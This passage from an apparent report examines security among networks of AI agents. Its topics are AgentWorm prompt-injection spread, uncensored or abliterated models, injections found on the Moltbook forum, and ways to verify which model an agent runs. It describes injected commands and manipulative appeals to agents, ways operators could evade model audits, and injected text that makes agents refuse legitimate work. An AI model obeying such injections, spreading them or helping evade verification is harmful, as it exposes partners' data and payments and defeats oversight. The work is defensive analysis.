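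The AgentWorm results support the same conclusion for some models. Direct-message attacks on GLM-5 succeeded 62% of the time when the hostile task was to collect information about its machine, but only 16% of the time when the task was to fetch further orders from the attacker. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the averages across all models that the task hardly matters, but the GLM-5 results do not fit that conclusion. They also report that agents often refused, on safety grounds, to edit their own instruction files. A model with those refusals removed might save the attacker's instructions more often. Removing refusals would make less difference to MiniMax, which seldom refused.

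The damage abliteration does to injection resistance also depends on what the edit removes. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* acknowledges that the direction it found might represent a concept such as harm or danger rather than refusal itself. If so, suppressing it could make a model worse at recognising dangerous instructions from any source. If suppressing it affects only the decision to refuse, the model might still ignore an instruction from the wrong person.

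A limited search found no controlled study comparing a model's injection resistance before and after abliteration. Researchers could run the nearby-goal tests on GLM-5.3 and an abliterated copy. The incorrect but harmless goals would be especially informative, because refusal training should have little effect on how often a model follows them. If the copy followed even those goals more often than the original, the edit would have damaged more than refusal.

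Removing refusals might protect an agent against injected text that makes agents refuse legitimate work. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studied such text and found that putting caution first backfired most with the models that were otherwise hardest to fool. In the claims network, an attacker might falsely claim in a packing list that the shipment records contain evidence of a crime and that no agent may process them. The haulier's uncensored model would probably ignore this warning and continue with the claim, while the insurer's more careful agent might stop.

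### How far a bad message can travel

Whether an infection spreads depends on how many agents each infected agent can reach and how easily they succumb. Zhang and colleagues estimate this with a standard model from the study of epidemics. In each round, an infected agent contacts k others and infects each with probability p, while people find and clean a share γ of the infected agents. The share of agents that remain infected in the long run is

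1 − γ꜀/β꜀, where β꜀ = ln(1 + kp) and γ꜀ = −ln(1 − γ)

Here β꜀ and γ꜀ are the rates of infection and cleaning in continuous time. With five contacts and 5% of infections cleaned per round, about 95% of agents would remain infected even if all of them ran Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of the five models. If people cleaned half of the infected agents each round, 37% of agents would remain infected in a network running Kimi and 58% in one running MiniMax.

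The formula implies that an infection dies out when kp is less than γ/(1 − γ). If people clean half the infected agents each round, this limit is 1. With five contacts, p would have to be below 0.20, and none of the tested models came close. With two contacts, kp is 0.8 for Kimi, so the infection would die out, but 1.12 for GLM-5, so it would persist. Fewer contacts can therefore make up for some weakness in the model, provided people also clean infected agents.

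These projections are probably too pessimistic for direct messages, which become less effective as agents reword them. They also assume that agents meet at random and that every contact includes the repeated attempts used in the trials. A group as small as the claims network needs a simpler calculation.

Suppose the supplier's agent has picked up a hostile instruction, and the insurer's agent holds the medical file. Each ordinary agent has a 40% chance of obeying an instruction and passing it on. To show the largest effect a dark model could have, suppose the haulier's agent, which runs one, always does both.

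If all messages pass through the haulier's agent at the hub, the instruction infects the insurer's agent 40% of the time. With an ordinary agent at the hub, the instruction would have to get past two agents that might resist, and the chance would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the haulier's agent is a leaf, its model makes no difference to this route.

In a fully connected network, the supplier's agent can contact the insurer's directly, so the chance is at least 40% whatever model the haulier runs. If we count the direct route and the routes with one go-between, and treat the attempts as independent, the chance is about 58% with four ordinary agents and 70% when the haulier runs the dark model. The dark model adds less here because the instruction already has other ways to reach the insurer.

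The insurer can protect the file by giving its agent no way to send anything to outside addresses, so the file stays where it is even if the agent obeys the instruction. But the agent could still pass the instruction to the retailer's agent, as some of the Kimi agents did after they failed to carry out the hostile task. To prevent this, the insurer would also have to limit what its agent can send to partners. It can't block those messages entirely, because the agent needs to send some to settle a claim.

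## Moltbook and why open networks cannot exclude dark models

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, and people may only watch. Within a week it claimed 1.5 million members, and nobody could say which models they ran. The insurer knows which three firms its agent deals with, and somebody can phone the haulier if a message looks odd, but an agent on Moltbook has no such list of partners.

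### How an agent joined

Matt Schlicht, the entrepreneur behind Moltbook, says his AI assistant built the site and he wrote none of the code. Most members use OpenClaw, the agent program that Zhang and colleagues attacked in their AgentWorm experiments. The owner of each OpenClaw agent chooses its model. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gives Claude, GPT and Gemini as examples. The model can also run on the owner's computer, as the Brazilian magazine Exame points out in *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026).

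Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, described how agents joined in the first days. The owner sent the agent a link to an instruction file on Moltbook's site. The agent followed the instructions to register an account and get a link for its owner, who could claim the account by posting on X. The file also included instructions to fetch another file from Moltbook every four hours or so and follow the instructions in it. Willison pointed out that whoever ran the site, or broke into it, could therefore give orders to all of these agents.

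Owners did not have to claim their agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), so an account could have no known person behind it. If an owner did claim an agent, Moltbook received the owner's X username but no information about the model. An OpenClaw agent's configuration files stay on the owner's machine, where Moltbook cannot read them, so an owner could swap the model unnoticed.

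### How many agents there were

Moltbook's homepage listed 32,912 agents in a screenshot that Willison published on 30 January. A day later the count was 1,489,468. Some of that growth came from the security researcher Gal Nagli, who said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single OpenClaw agent, according to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*.

The security firm Wiz later saw the site's records and found only about 17,000 human owners. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* calculates an average of 88 agents per owner. The average is misleading because Nagli alone accounts for a third of the agents and many others probably had no registered owner. Reid and colleagues cite the gap between agents and owners in their Australian framework as some evidence that people fabricated identities. It is better evidence of how easy it was to create an identity, since Moltbook did not limit how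 fast anyone could register.

Far fewer agents were active than registered. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 active agents, which had written 4 million posts and 19 million comments. By October, Moltbook's own count of registered agents had reached 2.92 million.

### The attacks of the first days

On 31 January, Wiz's researchers found a database key in the code that Moltbook sends to every visitor's browser. Such keys are normally harmless because the database has rules limiting who can see what, but Moltbook had not set any. The key gave access to 1.5 million agents' login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained the agents' credentials for OpenAI's services. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent.

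Visitors could also change others' posts. Wiz tested this by editing an existing post without logging in. Moltbook's first fix stopped outsiders from reading the tokens but left posts open to editing for another 75 minutes. The last fix came a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact. Moltbook later reset every token, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

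In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) analysed 19,802 posts from the first 72 hours, a little under half of the total. They found prompt injections in 506 (2.6%). One account, thehackerman, made 60 posts, of which 59 were duplicates. These contained instructions for any agent reading them to upvote the post and follow a particular account, which is closer to advertising than to theft.

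Comments contained a few more attacks. One account wrote 17 of the 28 comments that included ready-made commands for other agents to run. It also told readers that any hesitation they felt was "trained compliance" and not their own judgement. This argument is suited to agents with safety training, since a dark model would have little hesitation to overcome.

Riegler and Gautam did not measure whether any agent obeyed, yet they call the techniques effective and describe the accounts that never posted as a possible dormant botnet (hijacked machines waiting for orders). A count of hostile posts supports neither claim, and many of the silent accounts may never have had an agent behind them. Votes are also poor evidence of what agents believed. One post had 315,446 upvotes, although only 8,827 accounts had written any of the posts in the sample. The researchers say that someone may have manipulated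 the votes.

Some of the 506 hostile posts may also not have come from the accounts shown on them. Riegler and Gautam collected their data before Moltbook had finished its repairs, when anyone who had found the key could have edited a post or written one under another agent's name.

Later counts were higher. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a self-published master's project, reports an injection rate of 18.85% in a first collection of 47,735 posts and comments and 10.07% in a larger one of 137,014. Keane attributes the difference to one very active account that was over-represented in the first collection. But the 4,209 injections he reports for that collection are only 8.8% of 47,735, so unless he used a smaller base to calculate the 18.85%, the rate did not fall. All three rates depend heavily on what counts as an injection and which days the sample covers.

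### Which models the agents ran

Nobody seems to have measured this. The nearest attempt is in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026), which is mainly about how the agents' language changed over time. To check that one family of models was not causing a result, the researchers searched the introductory posts of 10,465 agents for names such as Claude, GPT, Llama and Qwen.

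About 64% of the agents mentioned none of the names searched for. Another 23% mentioned only OpenClaw, which works with many models. Claude came up in 1,014 introductions and GPT in 35. An agent may name a model that it does not run, and the search had no term for uncensored or abliterated models. If an agent running an abliterated Qwen introduced itself as Qwen, it would have looked the same as an agent running the official release.

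Other signs suggest that Claude was common on Moltbook. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* says that Claude powered many of the agents, and links this to the many posts about consciousness, a subject that copies of Claude tend to drift toward when they talk to each other. Willison found a post by an agent that had produced garbled text when it tried to explain the copy protection on PlayStation 2 discs. The agent wrote that only Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to have the problem. Willison thought that the agent had run into Anthropic's content filter. At least some agents therefore probably had working safeguards.

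A better survey of Moltbook may be possible. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, identified an agent's base model with 98% accuracy from a few turns of ordinary conversation. Their classifier can identify only models it was trained on, so the survey would need training examples from altered copies as well as the originals.

None of these sources links any of the attacks to a dark model. A person could have typed the hostile posts, because Moltbook accepted ordinary web requests from anyone and did not check that the sender was an AI. A short script could have made the 59 duplicates. An ordinary model would probably also have written a request for upvotes.

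### Why nobody can keep a dark model out

Meta, which confirmed in March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, has the power to close accounts on the site. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined Meta's AI laboratory. According to Exame, an owner who claims an agent now has to confirm an email address as well as post on X. Moltbook can also set a reverse captcha, a test that a machine passes more easily than a person, before it publishes a post. At the start of October, 214,000 accounts, or 7.3% of the total, had a verified owner.

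These checks establish that a program is posting and, for a minority of accounts, that a person has claimed it. An uncensored model passes both. Meta could ban such models, but it would have no direct way to find them because only text reaches its servers. Attestation could show which model an agent is running if operators had suitable hardware and agreed to use it.

Even if Meta found a dark model and closed the account, the operator could register again under another name. Reid and colleagues treat this as a basic weakness of open environments, where an agent can cheat one partner and approach the next under a new identity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* adds that one operator can cheaply run many agents and deny owning any of them.

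A reputation system might not help. An operator who controls four accounts can use three of them to vouch for the fourth, which then looks trustworthy to an agent that checks its record. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues also report that when language models summarise feedback about an agent, they give praise more weight than criticism. The researchers know of no working reputation system that deals with both problems.

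Websites once had a similar identity problem, and Let's Encrypt, a free and automatic service, now issues many of the certificates that let a browser confirm which site it has reached. Nobody runs an equivalent for agents. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to the agents they host, but they have no reason to vouch for a program on somebody else's server, where a dark model is likely to run. A certificate service for agents would make it harder for an expelled operator to return and would give injured parties somebody to pursue. However, its certificates would identify the operator, who could still change the model after receiving one.

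Operators who leave Moltbook, or are expelled from it, can list their agents on public directories elsewhere. Reid and colleagues describe a group of agents, run by the organisation Sage, that listed themselves on two such directories, where other agents could find them. No platform can reliably tell all the others that it has withdrawn a credential. The operators also keep their models, since nobody can recall published weights.

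Operators have a reason to go to this trouble. The owner of the agent that could not explain PlayStation discs would benefit immediately from a model that refuses less, while much of any harm would fall on others. Suppose, with invented figures, that an uncensored model saves the haulier $500 a year but causes an expected loss of $4,000 a year, shared equally by every firm in the network. In a network of four firms, he bears $1,000 of that loss, so switching isn't worth it. In a network of 100, he bears only $40, so he gains $460 a year by switching, even though the group as a whole loses a net $3,500.

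This calculation assumes that he knows about the risk and that nobody makes him pay for the damage. If the others could trace a loss to his agent and charge him for it, the size of the network would matter less. Most accounts on Moltbook had no verified owner, so the others would often not know whom to charge.

The claims network is better protected because its members are few and have signed an agreement. But its membership can change without anyone deciding to admit a new firm. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by Zenity Labs, a security company, that used a prompt injection to make an OpenClaw agent open a new chat connection and accept messages from the attacker's Telegram bot. If the retailer's agent were compromised in the same way, an outsider with an unknown model could influence the claims without applying to join.

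### An illustration with 100 operators

Nobody knows what share of operators run dark models, so the following figures are only an illustration. Suppose that 1% of them do, and that each operator chooses independently. The chance that a group of n operators includes at least one dark model is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For the four firms this is about 4%, and for a group of 100 it is 63%. Among the 17,000 owners in Moltbook's records there would almost certainly be some, with an expected number of 170.

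Here n is the number of operators. If one company runs 100 agents on the same model, they count as a single choice. Operators' choices are also probably not independent, since operators read the same forums and rent from the same suppliers. If dark models cluster, some groups will have several and more groups will have none, so the chance that a typical group of 100 has at least one would be lower than 63%.

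The formula also shows how well an entry check would have to work. To bring the chance for 100 operators below 5%, the check would have to cut the share of dark models among those admitted from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000. It would need to catch about 95% of them, and keep catching them after they had joined.

The 63% figure is only the chance that a dark model is present. That model may never receive a request that a safety-trained model would refuse, and limits on the other agents may stop any harm it attempts. If one dark model in ten caused harm, a group of 100 agents would have about a 10% chance of including a harmful one.

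Even a network with no dark models would need protection from its own members, as the cheating in DeepMind's mathematics experiment showed.

### Networks that outsiders cannot read

Researchers could count the injections on Moltbook because it is public. Agents can also talk where no outsider can see them. A "private agent network", a term from 2026, is a loose population of agents that communicate through channels no single monitor can read. These agents remember things between sessions, copy useful behaviour from each other, and act through tools and payments.

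People who worry about such networks argue that the parts already exist and are improving, including messaging services for agents that do not monitor content. They do not claim that a complete network exists. Independent people own the agents, so nobody can impose rules on all of them. If agents communicate mostly out of sight, not having seen them coordinate on a large scale is only weak evidence that they don't.

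The strongest objection is that the parts exist, but different people built them for different purposes and nobody has shown that they work together as a network. Finding one such network would go a long way towards proving the argument, but no number of failed searches could rule it out. It therefore needs positive evidence before it can justify burdensome measures.

Moltbook offers little of that evidence. In the first week, screenshots of posts in which agents proposed talking in private spread widely, but Platformer found that several of these posts were fake, apparently made to promote commercial services. CNBC's reporting, as TechRadar summarises it, suggested that people had explicitly directed the agents' posts. Neither finding shows what happens in channels journalists cannot read.

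The argument holds without dark models, but they would weaken one defence, which is that suppliers can cut off an agent's operator. Most agents still need a commercial model, a cloud server and a way to pay, and the supplier of each can refuse service. An operator who runs an uncensored model on his own server doesn't need a model provider and may not need a cloud host. Payment firms and internet providers would still have some control over him, but they know less than a model provider does about what his agent is doing.

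### What open entry is worth

Attempts to keep out unknown agents can also block legitimate users. In October 2026 Instagram, which Meta also owns, took down the page of the No Kings protest movement for about 90 minutes as activists were mobilising across the United States. Meta said its systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts, according to Garbage Day's *Meta just accidentally confirmed it's blocking Claude*. No Kings replied that this made no sense, because it had posted only a few times that day. Meta's system only had to detect automated visitors. Recognising an agent whose model lacks safety training is harder, so a filter for dark models would probably make more such mistakes.

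A rule about models could also exclude people with good reasons for the model they chose. A clinic might run a local model, with its safety training intact, because it is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company. If a network admitted only agents from the large commercial providers, it would exclude the clinic as well as the haulier, and give those providers a say over who takes part.

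In return, an open forum gives its members information they would otherwise lack. Willison disliked much of what he read on Moltbook but also found useful technical advice, such as one agent's account of how it controlled its owner's phone. Exame found that the share of posts about building agents rose from 15.7% in the site's first weeks to 27.6% in June to September, while the share about security and permissions doubled to 13.8%. Some of September's most popular posts discussed how an agent's old approvals can remain in effect after its authority to act has ended, which would interest anyone who runs a claims network.

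Exame also found that ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts in the later sample, up from 6% for the ten busiest accounts in the early one. A site could therefore keep much of this discussion if it let anyone read but only known operators post. It would lose posts from new, unknown contributors, and its administrators still would not know which models the known operators used.

The risk of letting any agent join depends mainly on what the agents reading its posts can do. Many OpenClaw agents have access to their owners' email and passwords, and Fortune (2026) quotes the security researcher Nathan Hamiel's warning that anyone who gives an insecure program that much access is "going to get owned". For such an agent, the harm from one successful prompt injection could outweigh the benefit of a year of good advice. An agent on a spare computer with no private data could read the same posts at little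 risk.

The claims network should stay closed. Its agents can approve payments, and it gains almost nothing from strangers because only the four firms have records of the shipments. If the retailer's staff want tips from Moltbook, they can get them through a separate agent that has no access to the claims.

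## Checking which model another agent runs

Suppose the retailer needs a courier for small parcels, and its agent contacts a courier's agent it has never dealt with. The courier says that his agent runs the official release of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, on his own server. He may be right, he may have carelessly downloaded an abliterated copy, or he may be lying. The retailer's agent can ask for evidence.

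Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, identify six kinds of grounds on which one agent might trust another. A claim is the agent's own description of itself, and a brief is a credential signed by someone else. Proof covers cryptographic evidence and signed reports from secure hardware. The others are stake (a deposit that the operator loses for misconduct), reputation, and constraint, which limits what the agent can do. A deposit gives the courier a reason to tell the truth about his model, but only if the retailer can catch him lying.

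### What an agent card contains

Many agents describe themselves to other agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), a message format that Google released in April 2025. More than 150 organisations support it, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). Each agent publishes a small file, called a card, at a fixed web address. Other agents read the card before they send work to that agent.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the card to list the agent's name, description, version, skills, web addresses, optional features and the types of file it handles. The operator can add other details, such as the name of his organisation. The card has no field for the model. The operator chooses the version number, which applies to the agent as a whole, so the courier could replace his model and leave the card unchanged. A2A's designers left the model out on purpose because, as Ghumare explains,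 they assumed that an agent would not learn another agent's model, tools, memory or plans.

A2A allows extensions, so the courier and the retailer could agree to add a model field, but the courier would fill it in himself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes agent cards as "fundamentally self-claims" and asks who vouches for them.

The operator can also sign the card with a private key. His software first puts the card into a standard format, so that the same contents always produce the same bytes. The retailer's agent checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the card since it was signed. The check therefore catches an attacker who copies the courier's card and changes only the address for sending work. A valid signature does not show that the card was true when the courier signed it. Ghumare adds that the retailer still has to decide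 separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

A third-party credential identifies an agent's operator but not the model the agent runs. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid identity credentials while running a compromised model.

An honest, careful courier would fill in the model field correctly, but a careless one would mistakenly enter "Qwen2.5-32B", and a dishonest one would enter whatever won him the work. Reading the card is also risky because its text goes into the retailer's model and may contain a prompt injection.

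### Testing what the agent does

The retailer's agent could send ten requests that official releases usually refuse and reject any agent that complies with at least five. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports average compliance rates of 74.1% for altered models and 18.8% for unmodified ones. If every model complied at the average rate for its type and its answers were independent, this rule would catch about 98% of altered models and wrongly reject about 3% of unmodified ones. Real models differ from the averages, so the error rates would probably be higher.

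This test would probably expose a careless operator running an uncensored model. A dishonest operator could put a filter in front of the model to refuse anything that looks like a test, or forward those requests to the official release.

Other tests identify a model by its quirks. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where it tends to repeat the same wrong answer. In tests on 16 commercial services, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved the seller money and wrongly rejected none of 16 honest controls. Sixteen controls are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a test that wrongly rejects 17% of honest services would still pass all 16 about 5% of the time.

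These methods may also miss the model the retailer most wants to find. *CertClaim* (2026) notes that a model derived from the claimed one resembles it more closely than it resembles any other model. An abliterated Qwen keeps most of the original's knowledge, and presumably most of its mistakes, so a fingerprint could confirm that it is Qwen.

Since Qwen's weights are public, the retailer could instead run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the courier's. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a statistical question about whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. It uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

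MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are different answers from the courier's agent, and k scores how similar two answers are, for example by counting the positions where their characters match. If both agents run the same model in the same way, answers from different agents are as similar as answers from the same agent, and the result is close to zero.

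*DiFR* (2025) describes another method. For each prompt, it collects one answer from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. It then ranks the service's answer among the local ones by how likely the model was to produce each. If the service runs the same model, every rank should be equally common.

Fafuła's stock predictions give an idea of how many answers such a comparison might need. His two versions of Gemma differed by 12.2 percentage points in how often they predicted a rise. A standard test of two proportions needs about 260 independent answers from each version to detect that difference, assuming a 5% false-alarm rate, an 80% chance of detection and rises in about half the predictions. Detecting the 7.4-point difference between his two versions of Qwen would take about 720 from each. The retailer could probably collect that many answers from a regular partner,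 but not from a stranger before the first parcel.

An honest courier can also fail such a test. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared providers that offered the same model, and their method flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. The providers did differ, either in the precision of their stored weights or in their low-level code. A courier who had compressed the official Qwen to fit his server might therefore appear to have replaced it. A test with a low published false-alarm rate might still flag him. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), for example, counts false alarms only for services that run the claimed model with the auditor's own settings.

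*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate honest changes in settings from a change of model. It calculates how surprising each answer is to the claimed model:

score = (surprisal of the answer − expected surprisal at temperature T) / standard deviation

Surprisal measures how unlikely an answer is under the model, and temperature controls how random the answers are. Legitimate changes in settings tend to shift the surprisal of all the answers together, while a different model produces some answers that remain unusual at every temperature. An abliterated copy may produce few such answers, since it behaves almost the same as the original on most requests.

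### An operator who uses the dark model only sometimes

The courier could run the official Qwen for most requests and send only a few to a dark model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) includes this kind of random substitution in its list of ways to evade an audit. If he sends 5% of requests to the dark model at random, the chance that at least one of 20 checks reaches it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

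The retailer would need 59 checks to raise the chance of catching the courier to 95%. These figures assume that every check that reaches the dark model detects it, and that the courier cannot tell checks from ordinary requests. If checks that reached the dark model detected it only half the time, 20 checks would catch him 40% of the time. If he could recognise every check and answer it with the official Qwen, the checks would never catch him.

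More checks also produce more false accusations. With a 1% chance of a false alarm on each check, an honest courier would have an 18% chance of failing at least one of 20 checks.

These calculations overstate what the retailer could detect, because one ordinary answer seldom reveals which model wrote it. The usual alternative is to look for a difference across many answers, but that difference shrinks if the other model is used only occasionally. If only 5% of predictions came from Fafuła's abliterated Gemma, the 12.2-point gap would shrink to 0.61 points. Detecting a gap 20 times smaller takes 400 times as many answers, so the retailer would need about 105,000 from each side. Zhang, Zhang and Qin's method detected a 30% diversion of requests 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, but only among pairs of models that were already sufficiently distinct.

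A dishonest courier might also use the dark model selectively, such as only when a customer claims that the courier lost a parcel. The retailer's checks would then have to look like real claims about lost parcels, because any other request would go to the official model.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Many processors include a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area where a program can run without the rest of the machine reading or altering it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint checks and that cloud companies rent them out. For the courier, attestation would work as follows:

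1. When the agent starts, the secure hardware, or software that it has already checked, computes a hash of the agent's program and weights. A hash is a short number that changes completely if anyone alters even one weight.
2. The retailer's agent sends a new random number as a challenge.
3. The hardware signs the hash and the random number together, using a key that the manufacturer can vouch for.
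4. The retailer's agent checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the hash with that of the official Qwen release.

The random number stops the courier from resending a report that he saved before he changed models. The hardware should also sign the key that protects the agents' connection. Otherwise one machine could answer the challenge with the official Qwen while another, running a dark model, wrote the messages.

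An abliterated copy that resembles the original in conversation has a different hash, so the careless courier would fail and discover his mistake. The honest courier would pass if the retailer had approved his exact file. Compressed copies of the official release also have their own hashes, so somebody has to decide which ones to approve.

The hash has to cover more than the main weights. An adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves, could remove refusals without changing the main file's hash. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes a system called Omega that measures the agents, base models, adapters and tools. Omega includes the resulting identity in the messages between agents, so each recipient can check it before cooperating.

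*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's model, tools and system prompt just before each run and blocks the run if any has changed. Its designers have so far tested it only in a simulation that compared values within one program, without signed reports from hardware. The system also does not repeat the check on agents that a request reaches later, so the courier's agent could pass and then hand the retailer's parcel to a subcontractor's agent that nobody had checked.

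To fake a report, a dishonest courier would have to break the hardware's security. Hu and Rong warn of side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing or power use, and of tampering in the supply chain. The courier also keeps the server in his own office, where he has unlimited time to open it. The retailer could reduce that risk by accepting reports only from secure machines in a cloud company's data centre, but it would then have to trust the company to prevent the courier from getting physical access to them.

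Attestation is also harder if the courier uses a commercial model such as Claude. The weights are on machines the courier does not control, so his server can attest only the program that calls the model. Anthropic or its cloud host would have to supply the evidence about the model itself.

### Cryptographic proofs of a model's output

The courier's machine produces a reply along with a cryptographic proof that particular weights generated the reply from a particular prompt. The retailer's agent can check the proof without running the model or relying on a chip manufacturer.

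A simpler problem shows how checking can take much less work than computing. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the courier says that multiplying A by B gives C. The retailer can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

A wrong C almost always fails the test. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the test takes about 75 million multiplications, while computing AB in the ordinary way takes 125 billion. Proofs of a whole model use more complex random tests, which also cover the steps between multiplications and let the retailer check the result without having the weights.

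In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) applied such a proof to the courier's model, Qwen2.5-32B. Anyone can compute a short commitment from the publicly released weights, and this commitment identifies them much as a hash does. Proving the computation for 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and cost about 6.4 cents at public rental prices. The proof was about 135 megabytes, and one processor core took 19 seconds to check it.

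The courier would have to run a slightly different model to use this method. Ordinary models compute with rounded decimals, so their results can change with the hardware or the number of requests processed at once. Solberg therefore converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result everywhere. The converted Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a school mathematics test.

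Other systems make different compromises. Their times were measured on different machines and with different lengths of text, so they give a rough idea of how long these checks take but can't be used to rank the systems by speed.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to check | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds | Whole computation |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds | Whole computation, 4,096 tokens |
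| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama-2-70B | 1,259 seconds | 46 seconds | 5 of 163 parts, at most 8 tokens |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which compares zkLLM with a method that needs much less computation. In that method, the courier's machine commits to all its intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only the values along a path through the model. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes and takes 12 milliseconds to check. Each check covers a small part of the computation, so it gives less assurance than a proof of the whole.

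*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also checks only part of the work. It divides Llama-2-70B into 163 parts and requires the operator to commit to the values passed between them, then provide proofs for three random parts and two others. If a dark model differed from the original in half of the parts open to random selection, the three random proofs would detect it about 88% of the time. A change to only one of those parts would go undetected about 98% of the time. The proving time in the table also leaves out the whole-number computation, which took more than 97% of the time for each reply, so the complete run must have taken at least 13 hours.

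Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that works on a model with about 400 billion parameters and keeps the weights secret. By default it proves only one token of a reply. That would be weak evidence about a long message from the courier, since another model could have written the rest.

The retailer can avoid most of the computation that a proof requires by repeating some of the work itself. TOPLOC, which Solberg compares with his own system, stores a compact record of a model's intermediate results so that somebody with the same weights can rerun the request and compare the results. The rounding differences make the match approximate, and the retailer needs a machine large enough to run the model.

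A complete proof would catch the careless courier, because his abliterated weights do not match the official commitment. A dishonest courier could not forge a proof without breaking the cryptography or finding a bug in the software. The honest courier would pass after a delay, which would matter less in a claims network than in a live conversation.

### What a perfect proof would leave open

Knowing which weights the agent runs tells the retailer little about how it will behave. Hu and Rong write that "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment." Zhang and colleagues' AgentWorm spread between agents running ordinary model releases, which would have passed any check of their weights. An approved model file may also contain hidden behaviour that nobody has found. Even a well-behaved model can argue for a false claim if the courier's system prompt contains that instruction, which is one reason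 to include the prompt in the attestation.

A proof also covers only the model that the courier chose to prove. He could have an uncensored model write a false account of a lost parcel, then tell the official Qwen to repeat it word for word. The proof would be valid because Qwen did output the message.

The retailer might notice the trick if it could read the full prompt, but the courier may have good reasons to keep his prompts private. Even the full prompt might not reveal the trick, because the false account could be in a driver's report that looks like any other document. The trick would be harder if the courier attested his whole agent and closed its connections to other models. But the agent would still have to accept documents from outside, and the retailer cannot tell who or what wrote them.

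### Privacy, cost and small operators

Verification may reveal information that an honest courier wants to protect. A proof about one reply refers to the prompt that produced it, which may contain another customer's address. Solberg's proofs also leak a little information about the model's weights. That is harmless for a public model, but he estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a private one. Even the model's name can help an attacker, because AgentWorm succeeded far more often against some models than others.

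An independent checker could limit this exposure. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes the standard internet design for attestation, in which one party examines the evidence and another relies on the result. The checker could tell the retailer that the courier runs an approved model without saying which one. Both firms would have to trust the checker, and the courier would still have to show it the evidence.

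The cost depends on how much the retailer wants to verify. If a disputed parcel takes 30 messages and each requires a 4,096-token proof, Solberg's figures imply that proving them all would cost $1.92 and take about 46 minutes. Proving only the final message, which commits the courier to a payment, would cost about 6 cents, but a dark model could have steered the 29 messages before it. Hu and Rong recommend keeping proofs for such high-impact steps and accepting weaker evidence when little is at stake. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the ERC-8004 standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain similarly offers client ratings for small tasks and attestation or cryptographic proofs for larger ones.

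Small firms have the strongest objection. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed proofs on an ordinary 32-thread processor. Proving 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, an old model with less than a billion parameters, took almost nine minutes, not counting the time to run the model or check the proof. A courier without a powerful graphics processor could not prove in any reasonable time that it ran a 32-billion-parameter model. If the retailer relied on reputation instead, established firms would have an advantage, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out.

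Attestation is more practical for these firms because the model runs once and the hardware signs a short report. The courier could rent a secure machine for the few hours a day when he handles claims. *AgenTEE* (2026) describes running agents in protected areas on users' own devices with recent Arm processors. It mainly protects the model maker's weights and the agent's code from other software on the device, but similar hardware could attest to a trading partner which small model an agent runs. A courier who can afford neither could still send the retailer a quote for somebody to read and accept.

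## Limiting what an agent can do whatever model it runs

If a person at the retailer reads the courier's quote before accepting it, it matters much less which model wrote the quote. The retailer can use software to apply the same idea to every message, assuming that any other firm's agent may be hostile and restricting what that agent's messages can cause. It can do this alone, whereas many of the controls Reid and colleagues describe for dealings between firms also need the other firms or public bodies to act. The restrictions apply only to the retailer's own agent.

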